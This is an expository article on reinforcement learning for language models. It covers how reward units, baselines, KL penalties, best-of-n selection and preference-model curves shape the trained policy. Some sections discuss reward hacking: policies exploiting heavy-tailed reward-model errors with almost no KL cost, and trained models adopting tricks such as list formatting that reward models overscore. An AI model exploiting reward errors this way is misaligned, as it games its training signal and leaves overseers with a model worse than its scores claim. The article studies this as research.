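### A KL penalty gives the reward a unit

A language model often receives one reward for a whole answer. Each episode is then a single step, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Multiplying the reward by a constant usually does, because most such training includes a KL penalty and multiplying changes the reward's size relative to that penalty.

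For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting policy, π(y) its probability under the new policy and r(y) its reward. The penalised objective is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* of π from π₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that this fact alone is enough to find the best policy, without calculus. Define a candidate

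π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Put this into the objective and the π₀ terms cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is a loss that is zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy. Dymetman notes that control theorists had this formula by the mid-2000s and that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

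Multiplying every reward by c changes the exponent to c × r(y)/β, which equals r(y)/(β/c), so it has the same effect as dividing β by c. This also holds for the whole ranking of policies under the penalised objective, because c × reward − β × divergence equals c × (reward − (β/c) × divergence). Adding a constant k to every reward multiplies every term, including those in Z, by e^(k/β), so this factor cancels. It cancels even if k differs between prompts, because each prompt has its own Z.

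Suppose a model starts out giving a careful answer 10% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time.

| Reward for careful answer | Reward for careless answer | β | Careful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 23% |
| 101 | 100 | 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 23% |

β sets how much extra reward it takes to move the model a given amount away from its starting policy. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 0.69 × β, the odds of the model giving the better answer rather than the other are double what they were under the starting policy. A value of β therefore only has meaning relative to the unit of the reward. If a team switches its judge from marks out of 1 to marks out of 10 and leaves β unchanged, it gets a very different model.

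A multiplier that varies between prompts does not cancel, unlike an added constant. Doubling the rewards only on mathematics prompts has the same effect as halving β for those prompts, and dividing each group's rewards by its own standard deviation can have a similar effect. Adding a constant for each *token* (a word fragment) also changes behaviour, because the total added then depends on the answer's length. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 per token multiplies the odds of an answer relative to one 100 tokens shorter by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

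### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is proportional to the policy's *entropy*, the average of −log π(y), which is 0 for a policy that always does the same thing and log k for one that chooses evenly among k options. If the starting policy chooses evenly, the KL divergence from it equals log k minus the entropy, so a KL penalty of strength β is the same as an entropy bonus of strength β minus a constant. The constant doesn't matter for a single choice, and the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(r/β). Multiplying the reward by c again has the same effect as dividing the strength of the bonus by c.

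In tasks with several steps, the exponent contains a *soft value*, which is the reward plus the best penalised return available afterwards. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the strength of the bonus is known, one can also recover the scale of the reward from the resulting policy, but not from an unpenalised optimum. The scale can be inferred from how often the system makes each mistake.

The constant log k matters when episodes vary in length, because an entropy bonus adds up to β log k on every step, whereas a KL penalty never adds anything. Suppose the robot that can finish, wander or quit chooses among four moves and gets a bonus of strength 0.5. If it can wander by moving at random, it earns 0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.69 per step, or 13.9 over 20 steps. Finishing earns at most 10 + 3 × 0.69 ≈ 12.1, with the full bonus on all three steps. The bonus makes wandering best, just as adding 1 per step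 did. A KL penalty towards random moves would not, because wandering would return 0.

### Baselines on the learner's own samples

Some constants change what training finds without changing which policy is best. The usual example is the baseline. As long as the learner trains on its own samples, the baseline cancels out of the average update and serves only to reduce noise.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't always reduce the variance of the updates. *ABC* (2026) analyses a choice between two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, where the learner picks the better one with probability p. The variance of a single update is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline, and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the average reward as the baseline. The baseline reduces the variance to zero at p = 0.5 but increases it above p = 2/3. At p = 0.9, the variance is 64 times as large with the baseline as without it.

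Two baselines can produce the same variance in a learner's updates and still lead it to different actions. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared such baselines. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is the same at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance value. The experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a learner that initially chose the worst one about 88% of the time. The learner followed the *natural* policy gradient, in which trying a rare action causes a large update. With the baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance value, all 15 runs found the best action. With the baseline at that value or 0.5 below it, some runs settled on the action with a reward of 0.7.

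The sign of the adjusted reward explains the difference. If the baseline is low, nearly every adjusted reward is positive, so whatever the learner tries becomes more likely. It then tries the same thing again, which raises the probability further. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes most adjusted rewards negative, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done. This slows learning but makes it harder to get stuck.

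The simplest case Chung and colleagues study has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. This is equivalent to adding 1 to both rewards and using no baseline. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, from smallest to largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action. They prove that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is some chance that the learner picks the worse action forever. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 rules this out, because then both outcomes make the learner more likely to choose the better action.

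The effect also appeared in a task with many steps, a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Learners with a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance value got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, but the learners did not fully converge on the best policy. The natural gradient makes the problem worse. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner in the two-action case eventually finds the better action, but they also saw it linger near the worse one when the baseline was negative. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), found that the average-reward baseline helps the natural gradient mainly by making updates less aggressive. The variance can stay unbounded with or without the baseline.

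### Baselines on another policy's samples

Language models are often trained on answers that an older copy of the model wrote, because generating new ones after every update is slow. The baseline, a constant subtracted from every reward, then affects the average update. Lowering it by δ adds δ times the update that would train the model to imitate the older copy. This extra update averages zero if the two copies are identical, but otherwise the constant affects what the model learns.

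Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the end point for a learner that can adjust the probability of each answer separately and makes no correction for the mismatch. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y under the sampling policy, and V the baseline. Each answer gets a weight w(y) = μ(y) × (r(y) − V). If V is below the sampling policy's mean reward, the learner's final probabilities are

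max(w(y) − τ, 0) / (mean reward − V),

with τ set so that they add up to 1. If V equals the mean, generally only the answer with the largest weight survives.

If an assistant receives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for poor, fair and good answers, and its training samples are 40% poor, 50% fair and 10% good, its mean reward is 1.7.

| Baseline | Poor | Fair | Good | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5% | 58.8% | 17.6% | 1.94 |
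| 1 | 0% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 2.29 |
| 1.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the final policy in the same way as recoding the rewards from 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 2. With a baseline of 1.7, good answers disappear because they were too rare in the samples to carry enough weight. If the learner then generates the next batch of samples, the baseline of 1 raises the share of good answers to 44% and then 62%, while the baseline of 1.7 leaves it at zero permanently. If training used the learner's own samples, the optimal policy would give only good answers under any of these baselines.

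Arnal and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 actions and then on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each prompt had 8 sampled answers, and the model that generated them was up to 250 training steps out of date. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group's mean reward, but seven further runs stayed stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower, a twentieth of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The collapse fits the theory, in which a baseline at or above the mean destroys the variety of answers, though they say larger experiments are still needed.

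Arnal and colleagues found that a very low baseline slows progress. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that using a baseline to stabilise this kind of training risks worse performance, because the baseline works by keeping the learner close to the sampling policy.

A KL penalty offers another solution. Rearranging the formula for the optimum shows that r(y) − β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] equals β log Z for every answer. If the baseline is also β log Z, every advantage at the optimum is zero, so the update vanishes whichever policy wrote the samples. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that for a broad class of updates the only alternative is to weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the learner to its probability under the sampling policy. The noise in those weights typically grows exponentially with the answer's length. At the optimum,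 the group mean equals the right baseline, provided that it averages the rewards after subtracting the penalty. Adding a constant to all rewards then changes nothing, because the mean moves with them. Deliberately lowering the baseline still adds imitation of the samples. Cao and colleagues show that this can be useful when the samples cover only some of the possible policies, and their guarantee uses a shift that shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

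### Step sizes

Multiplying all rewards by ten makes every plain policy-gradient step ten times longer. Most large models, however, train with Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying the whole objective by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, except for a tiny constant in the denominator that matters only when gradients are extremely small, so the step barely changes. But Adam rescales only the total gradient, so if the reward grows tenfold and the KL penalty or entropy bonus does not, the reward still gains weight relative to them.

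Adam does not cancel the effect of adding a constant to every reward. In the two-action case with p = 0.5, rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the average gradient is 0.25 and its root mean square is 0.35. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the average at 0.25 but raises the root mean square to about 50, so Adam's typical progress per step falls by a factor of about 140. Subtracting the mean reward first avoids this. In tasks that never end, adding 1 to every reward with a discount of 0.99 adds 100 to every return, and a learner that estimates returns has to estimate that 100 accurately before it can distinguish actions whose returns differ only slightly.

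*Gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, makes the scale matter again. Kostrikov and colleagues used Adam with a limit of 40 for their policy network. If two batches of data produce gradients of length 3 and 30, both are under the limit, so the second has ten times the influence of the first. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the lengths become 30 and 300. Clipping cuts the second to 40, which leaves it with only a third more influence than the first. Adam receives the gradients after clipping, so it cannot restore the original proportion.

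## When does an order-preserving curve change the result?

Taking the square root or the logarithm of a positive reward keeps all outcomes in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Whether this changes an optimizer's behaviour depends on how the optimizer uses the numbers and on whether the designer transforms the reward for each step, the return of a whole episode, or an average over many episodes.

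Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a job with a certain reward of 4 and a gamble with an equal chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has the higher mean, 5. Taking the square root of each reward gives the certain job a value of 2 and the gamble a mean of (0 + 3.16)/2 = 1.58, so the certain job now has the higher mean. Squaring the rewards instead favors the gamble even more, with a mean of 50 against 16 for the certain job. A curve that flattens as it rises, such as the square root, is *concave* and makes an optimizer averse to risk, while one that steepens, such as the square, is *convex* and makes it seek risk.

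If the robot chooses once and each option's outcome is certain, no increasing curve can change the best choice. The ranking of policies that choose at random can still change, as it did when the code for a good answer rose from 3 to 10.

### Steps, episodes and averages

Applying an order-preserving curve to each step's reward can change which choice is best, even when nothing is random. Suppose one route gives rewards of 4 and 4, and another gives 9 and 0. The uneven route has the higher return, 9 against 8. After taking the square root of each step's reward, the even route returns 2 + 2 = 4 and the uneven route returns 3 + 0 = 3. Taking the square root of the whole return instead keeps the uneven route ahead, at 3 against 2.83.

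Applying the square root to the whole return can also make the best choice depend on what the robot has already earned. With nothing earned so far, it prefers the certain 4 to the gamble. If it has already earned 100 in the same episode, the certain job gives √104 ≈ 10.20, while the gamble averages (√100 + √110)/2 ≈ 10.24. The preference switches when the robot's earnings pass 2.25, so a policy that ignores the running total cannot make the best choice in both cases.

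Applying an order-preserving curve to the *expected* return never changes the ranking of policies if nothing else enters the objective, because the policies are ranked by that number.

| The designer takes the square root of | Certain 4, or a gamble on 0 or 10 | 4 then 4, or 9 then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gamble | 9 then 0 |
| Each step's reward | Certain 4 | 4 then 4 |
| Each episode's return | Certain 4 | 9 then 0 |
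| The expected return | Gamble | 9 then 0 |

### Best-of-n depends on order alone

The simplest way to use a reward for a language model's whole answer is *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Applying an increasing curve to the rewards doesn't change which answer has the highest reward. If a model gives each of three answers with equal probability, best-of-2 returns the best one 56% of the time, the middle one 33% and the worst one 11%, whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000.

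How far best-of-n moves a model from its starting policy also depends little on the size of the rewards. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper limit on the KL divergence of log n − 1 + 1/n, which depends on n but not on the rewards. The limit is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that a reward model's error should be measured by how often it misorders a pair of typical answers. Earlier work used the squared difference between the learned reward and the true one, and concluded that best-of-n is suboptimal. But doubling the learned reward changes the squared difference without changing which answer best-of-n picks. Sriraman and Block prove that if the ordering error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is optimal for *win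 rate*, the chance that its answer beats one from the starting policy.

This result is limited because misordering few pairs does not guarantee a high average true reward. A rare mistake can lower the average a lot, and a large n makes best-of-n more likely to select one. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a fabrication that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The reward model still orders about 98% of pairs correctly. Best-of-2 returns a fabrication 2% of the time, but best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time. An order-preserving curve cannot help, because the fabrications still score highest. Sriraman and Block instead change the selection rule to penalise answers the starting policy was unlikely to give.

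*Soft best-of-n* chooses among the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(reward/temperature), so the gaps between rewards matter again. At a temperature of 1, an answer with a reward of 2 beats one with a reward of 1 in 73% of draws. Squaring the rewards raises this to 95%. This sensitivity is a risk, but Aminian and colleagues found that softening the choice also limits the damage from a poor reward model.

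### A KL penalty makes the gaps matter

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but raises the last multiplier to e⁴ ≈ 54.6.

| Change, with β = 1 | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
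|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Square each reward | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| Square root of each reward | 13% | 35% | 53% |
| Square root of the average reward | 20% | 31% | 49% |

Changing β cannot undo the squaring. The original gaps were equal, so the penalised optimum favoured the best answer over the middle one as strongly as the middle one over the worst. Squaring makes the upper gap three times the lower one, and changing β scales both by the same factor. With only two reward levels, such as right and wrong, there is only one gap, so any increasing curve has the same effect as a change in β.

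The last row of the table applies the curve to the average reward instead of to each reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves, under mild conditions, that a penalised objective still has a unique best policy when its reward term is any concave function of the whole policy. For the square root of the average reward, the best policy is the one the original rewards would give with β = 2.27. The curve's slope at the final average multiplies every reward, so the gaps between rewards stay equal. Without the penalty, the same curve would not have changed which policy is best.

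### Deriving a curve from a goal

If the curve matters, a designer needs some reason to choose one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one for rewards that come from people's comparisons of answers. Such rewards usually rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another is

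σ(reward of the one − reward of the other), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Their goal is a model that writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives each answer with probability proportional to

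(probability under the starting policy) × (chance that the answer is good).

With β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum has the same form, except that e^reward stands in place of the chance. The two match if the training reward is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good:

new reward = log σ(old reward − reward of the reference answer).

Other values of β raise the chance to the power 1/β, which makes the preference for good answers stronger or weaker.

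The curve is almost a straight line well below the reference, so an answer 5 units below gets about −5. Above the reference it flattens towards 0, so an answer 2 units above gets −0.13 and one 5 units above gets −0.01. Training therefore gains much more from improving a bad answer than from improving a good one by the same amount.

Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10. With the transformed rewards, it multiplies them by 1.01 (0.999/0.99). If the reference is a good answer, a person would barely notice the difference between the two answers. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward model probably can't reliably detect such a small difference, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

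Subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt is essential before applying a curve, because it removes an arbitrary constant. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all rewards for one prompt fits the comparisons equally well. The constant cancels in ordinary KL-penalised training, but a curve stops it from cancelling. If two answers have rewards of 0 and 2, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better one by 7.39, even if the reward model adds 5 to both. With a log-sigmoid curve and no reference, the multiplier is 1.76, but adding 5 to both rewards reduces it to 1.006, and the prompt then has almost no influence on training.

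### Adding transformed rewards

The logarithm also gives sums of rewards a meaning. Suppose an answer should be both helpful and harmless, and that the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer. The probability that the answer is good on both counts is then the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Adding the transformed rewards therefore trains for answers that are both helpful and harmless.

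Adding raw rewards gives a different result from adding transformed ones. Wang and colleagues compare a balanced answer, which beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, with a lopsided one, which does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. A raw reward, measured relative to the reference, is the logarithm of the odds of winning. The balanced answer has combined odds of 9 × 9 = 81, and the lopsided one has 9/11 × 99 = 81, so their raw rewards have the same sum. But the balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, compared with about 45% for the lopsided one. With transformed rewards, training therefore favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

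The independence assumption matters because two separate reward models contain no information about how the two judgements are correlated. An answer with a 70% chance of being good on each count could be good on both anywhere from 40% to 70% of the time. An answer with chances of 50% and 100% is good on both exactly half the time, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which answer is better.

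Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public human preference data, which has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the other half, for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalty strengths. For harmlessness, the reference reward was the reward of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of rewards, estimated from 64 answers per prompt drawn from the starting model.

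A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model acted as judges. Both rated the models trained on transformed rewards higher on each quality, at every distance from the starting policy. Those models produced fewer answers with very low or very high rewards. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a therapist or a lawyer, two tricks that the reward models scored highly.

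Wang and colleagues compared the sum of two transformed rewards, one for each quality, with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, both in KL-penalised training and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. An order-preserving transformation of a single reward cannot change which answer best-of-n picks, but transforming two rewards before adding them can, because the order of the sums depends on the size of the gaps in each reward. Best-of-n and training that stays close to the starting policy both leave little room for exploiting the reward model, so the gains in those settings are good evidence for the AND effect. The advantage grew as training moved further from the starting policy, which is consistent with a reduction in such exploitation.

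The evidence has two weaknesses. The test counted success on both qualities, which the new sum is designed to reward and the raw sum is not. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

Testing the two parts of the transformation separately confirmed the theory. Centring the rewards without applying the curve made no difference, as expected, because the constant it subtracts cancels. Applying the curve without centring, with a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, did worse than using the raw reward.

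### Different curves, different methods

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place the curve on the chance of preference itself. Let q be the chance that people prefer the model's answer to a comparison answer, and Ψ any non-decreasing function. Their objective is

average of Ψ(q) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

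If Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(q) equals the reward of the model's answer minus the reward of the comparison answer. Averaging over comparison answers makes the second term a constant, which does not affect the optimum. The optimum is therefore the same as for reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*), which trains a reward model on preferences and then maximises its reward under a KL penalty. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, also has this optimum. Setting Ψ(q) = q gives a method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call *identity preference optimization* (IPO).

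If every answer is compared with the same reference, the log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues corresponds to Ψ(q) = log q. The reward for the same kind of improvement differs sharply among the three curves.

| Curve Ψ(q) | Method | Change in odds when q rises from 50% to 60% | Change in odds when q rises from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| log[q/(1 − q)] | RLHF, DPO | × 1.50 | × 10.1 |
| log q | Log-sigmoid reward | × 1.20 | × 1.01 |
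| q | IPO | × 1.11 | × 1.01 |

The log-odds curve has no upper limit, so it can make the KL penalty useless. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model fits this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, however large the penalty's weight β is. Small samples make such one-sided data common. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of winning all of three comparisons, and the preference then looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward models underfit such data and never reach infinite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

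With IPO, the reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty still constrains the optimum. Suppose there are two answers, people always prefer the first, and the comparison answer is equally likely to be either. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a draw, the first answer has an average q of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The optimum multiplies the odds of the first by e^(0.5/β), which is 1.65 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.1. The exponent equals 1/(2β), which is the target for the change in log-odds between a preferred and a rejected answer in the training loss that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out.

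With the identity curve, the optimum depends on where the comparison answers come from, a drawback that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) examines. The log-odds curve avoids this under the Bradley–Terry model because it turns the comparison answers' rewards into a constant. For example, suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 2. Against a comparison answer with a reward of 0, people prefer them 73% and 88% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Against one with a reward of 2, the figures are 27% and 50%, a gap of 23 points. A team that collects comparisons against stronger answers therefore trains a different model, even if people's preferences and β stay the same.

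### Heavy-tailed errors

A curve also changes how often extreme rewards occur, which can determine whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the answer's true quality plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy within the limit.

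The proof raises the chance of an extreme answer slightly. Suppose a policy gives answers with rewards above a threshold t with probability 10/t. Those answers alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) × log[(10/t) / (original chance of exceeding t)].

| Threshold t | KL cost if the original chance is e^(−t) | KL cost if the original chance is 1/t³ |
|---|---|---|
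| 1,000 | 9.94 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 0.0003 |

With the exponential tail, raising the average reward by 10 always requires a KL divergence of about 10 from the starting policy. With the heavy tail, the required divergence approaches zero as the threshold t grows. At a threshold of a million, the policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but exploits an error in the reward once in 100,000 answers. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and not from true quality, average quality is no better than before.

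Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality are much less dangerous. The factor e^(reward/β) then splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so the penalised optimum favours quality just as it would if the reward had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that quality has no upper limit.

An increasing curve can turn a light-tailed reward into a heavy-tailed one, or the reverse. If the chance that a reward exceeds t is e^(−t), the chance that its square exceeds t is e^(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. If the chance is 1/t³, taking the logarithm turns it into e^(−3t), which is light-tailed. A designer who squares rewards to emphasise excellent answers may therefore make the KL penalty ineffective. Taking logarithms has a drawback when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading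 system, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Bounding its reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains and avoid huge losses.

The result also depends on whether the designer applies the curve before or after averaging. If a sigmoid is applied to each answer's reward before averaging, a policy that exploits errors in 1% of its answers can raise the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues show that if the designer instead applies the sigmoid to the average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty, every near-optimal policy is about as good as the starting one. Heavy-tailed errors can push the average high enough to saturate the sigmoid with almost no KL divergence, and after that, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence.

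Taking logarithms of the rewards does not help an optimizer that uses only their order. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. Applying an increasing curve, such as the logarithm, to both the rewards and the threshold does not change which answers pass.

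Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards and found none worth exploiting. Giving the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

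The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so its result is reassuring about the two models but not about reward models in general. Even when errors have light tails, training hard against a reward model can make answers worse if the errors depend on the answers' quality. Other researchers had already found that hard training against small reward models eventually makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the likely explanation.

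### Bending the penalty instead

Changing the penalty can have the same effect as bending the reward. The usual KL penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, an average over answers from the new policy π. The *forward* KL divergence averages log[π₀(y)/π(y)] over answers from the starting policy π₀. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the best policy under the forward penalty,

π(y) = π₀(y) × β/(Z\* − r(y)),

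where Z\* is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting this equal to the optimum for the reverse penalty shows that the two agree if the reverse version uses the reward

−β log(Z\* − r(y)) + a constant.

This curve is increasing and convex. For three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, Z\* is about 2.51. The forward penalty gives the answers shares of 13%, 22% and 65%, while the reverse penalty gives them 9%, 24% and 67%. Replacing the rewards with 0, 0.51 and 1.59 makes the reverse penalty produce the forward penalty's shares. Making the forward penalty produce the reverse penalty's shares requires a concave curve. Zhang and Ba derive similar curves for five other families of penalty.

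A team that switches penalties but keeps the same rewards therefore changes the effective gaps between answers, even if every answer keeps its rank. One fixed curve for all prompts couldn't undo the switch, because Z\* depends on the rewards and starting probabilities of all the answers to a prompt. For example, adding a fourth answer with a reward of 3 would change the curve for the other three.

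## Can a usable reward be recovered from rankings alone?

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Most training methods need numerical rewards, so the designer still has to convert the comparisons into numbers, even though collecting comparisons seems to avoid the choice of a code or a curve. This conversion can add a spacing between rewards that nobody chose.

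### What comparisons determine

Suppose a judge compares a delivery robot's routes and never makes a mistake. With enough comparisons, the designer learns how the routes rank. That ranking is enough to find the best route if each route's outcome is certain. But if some routes are occasionally blocked, the robot has to choose between gambles, which also requires the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

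Comparing sequences of different lengths reveals a little more. If the judge prefers one delivery to two pickups, but four pickups to one delivery, then a delivery is worth between two and four pickups, assuming no discounting. The sequences the environment allows determine how narrow such bounds can get.

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about a reward than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges make more mistakes when two options have similar rewards, so the error rate measures the difference between the rewards. If the judge prefers a step to no step 73% of the time, the logarithm of the odds is about 1, so the step's reward is about 1 relative to no step.

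Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of comparison leaves open, even with unlimited data.

| Comparisons | What they leave open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect, between sequences of any length | At least its scale; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps 0 at 0 |
| Perfect, between whole episodes | At least its scale and potential shaping |
| Bradley–Terry noise, between sequences of any length | Nothing |
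| Bradley–Terry noise, between whole episodes | Potential shaping |
| Between lotteries over whole episodes | Its scale and potential shaping |

The shaping in the table must give every starting state the same potential, so it adds the same constant to every return. None of the five kinds of data determines the rewards for steps that can never happen, either. The results for noisy comparisons assume that the designer knows how noisy the judge is, and Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

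### The noise curve sets the spacing

Suppose people prefer a fair answer to a poor one 60% of the time, and a good answer to the same poor one 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve, which gives reward gaps of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Other noise curves give different gaps in different units, so only the ratios of the gaps can be compared across curves.

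| Noise curve | Gap at 60% | Gap at 90% | Ratio | Predicted rate, good over fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 5.4 | 85.7% |
| Normal | 0.25 | 1.28 | 5.1 | 84.8% |
| Straight line | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 80.0% |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 0.32 | 3.08 | 9.5 | 88.9% |

Now suppose the system can either give a fair answer for certain or take a gamble that yields a good answer 19% of the time and a poor one otherwise. The gamble has a higher expected reward than the certain answer under the logistic curve but a lower one under the normal curve, although both curves fit the same two preference rates. The curves differ more at the extremes. Under the logistic curve, the reward gap grows a third more between preference rates of 90% and 99% than between 60% and 90%, while under the normal curve the two increases are almost equal.

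The noise in the judgments also sets the unit of the learned reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which the error in the reward difference has a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. If a team hires more careful judges, whose errors are half as large, the learned reward gaps double. If the KL penalty coefficient β stays the same, doubling the gaps has the same effect on the trained model as halving β.

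Comparisons can sometimes reveal the curve itself. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that one unknown curve turns every reward difference into a preference rate. Suppose two sets of rewards fit the same rates, each with its own curve. Then each gap in one set must be an increasing function m of the matching gap in the other. But gaps add up: the gap between poor and good is the gap between poor and fair plus the gap between fair and good. It follows that

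m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a positive constant. The comparisons then fix the spacing up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Kallus deals with the unknown scale by limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point, instead of charging for movement at a fixed β. Under such a limit, multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change the best policy.

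The argument requires at least three answers to some prompts and a rich range of gaps between answers. It can also take a lot of data. In the example, the logistic and normal curves predict rates of preferring good to fair that differ by less than one percentage point. Telling the curves apart from that pair alone would take about 6,000 comparisons, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

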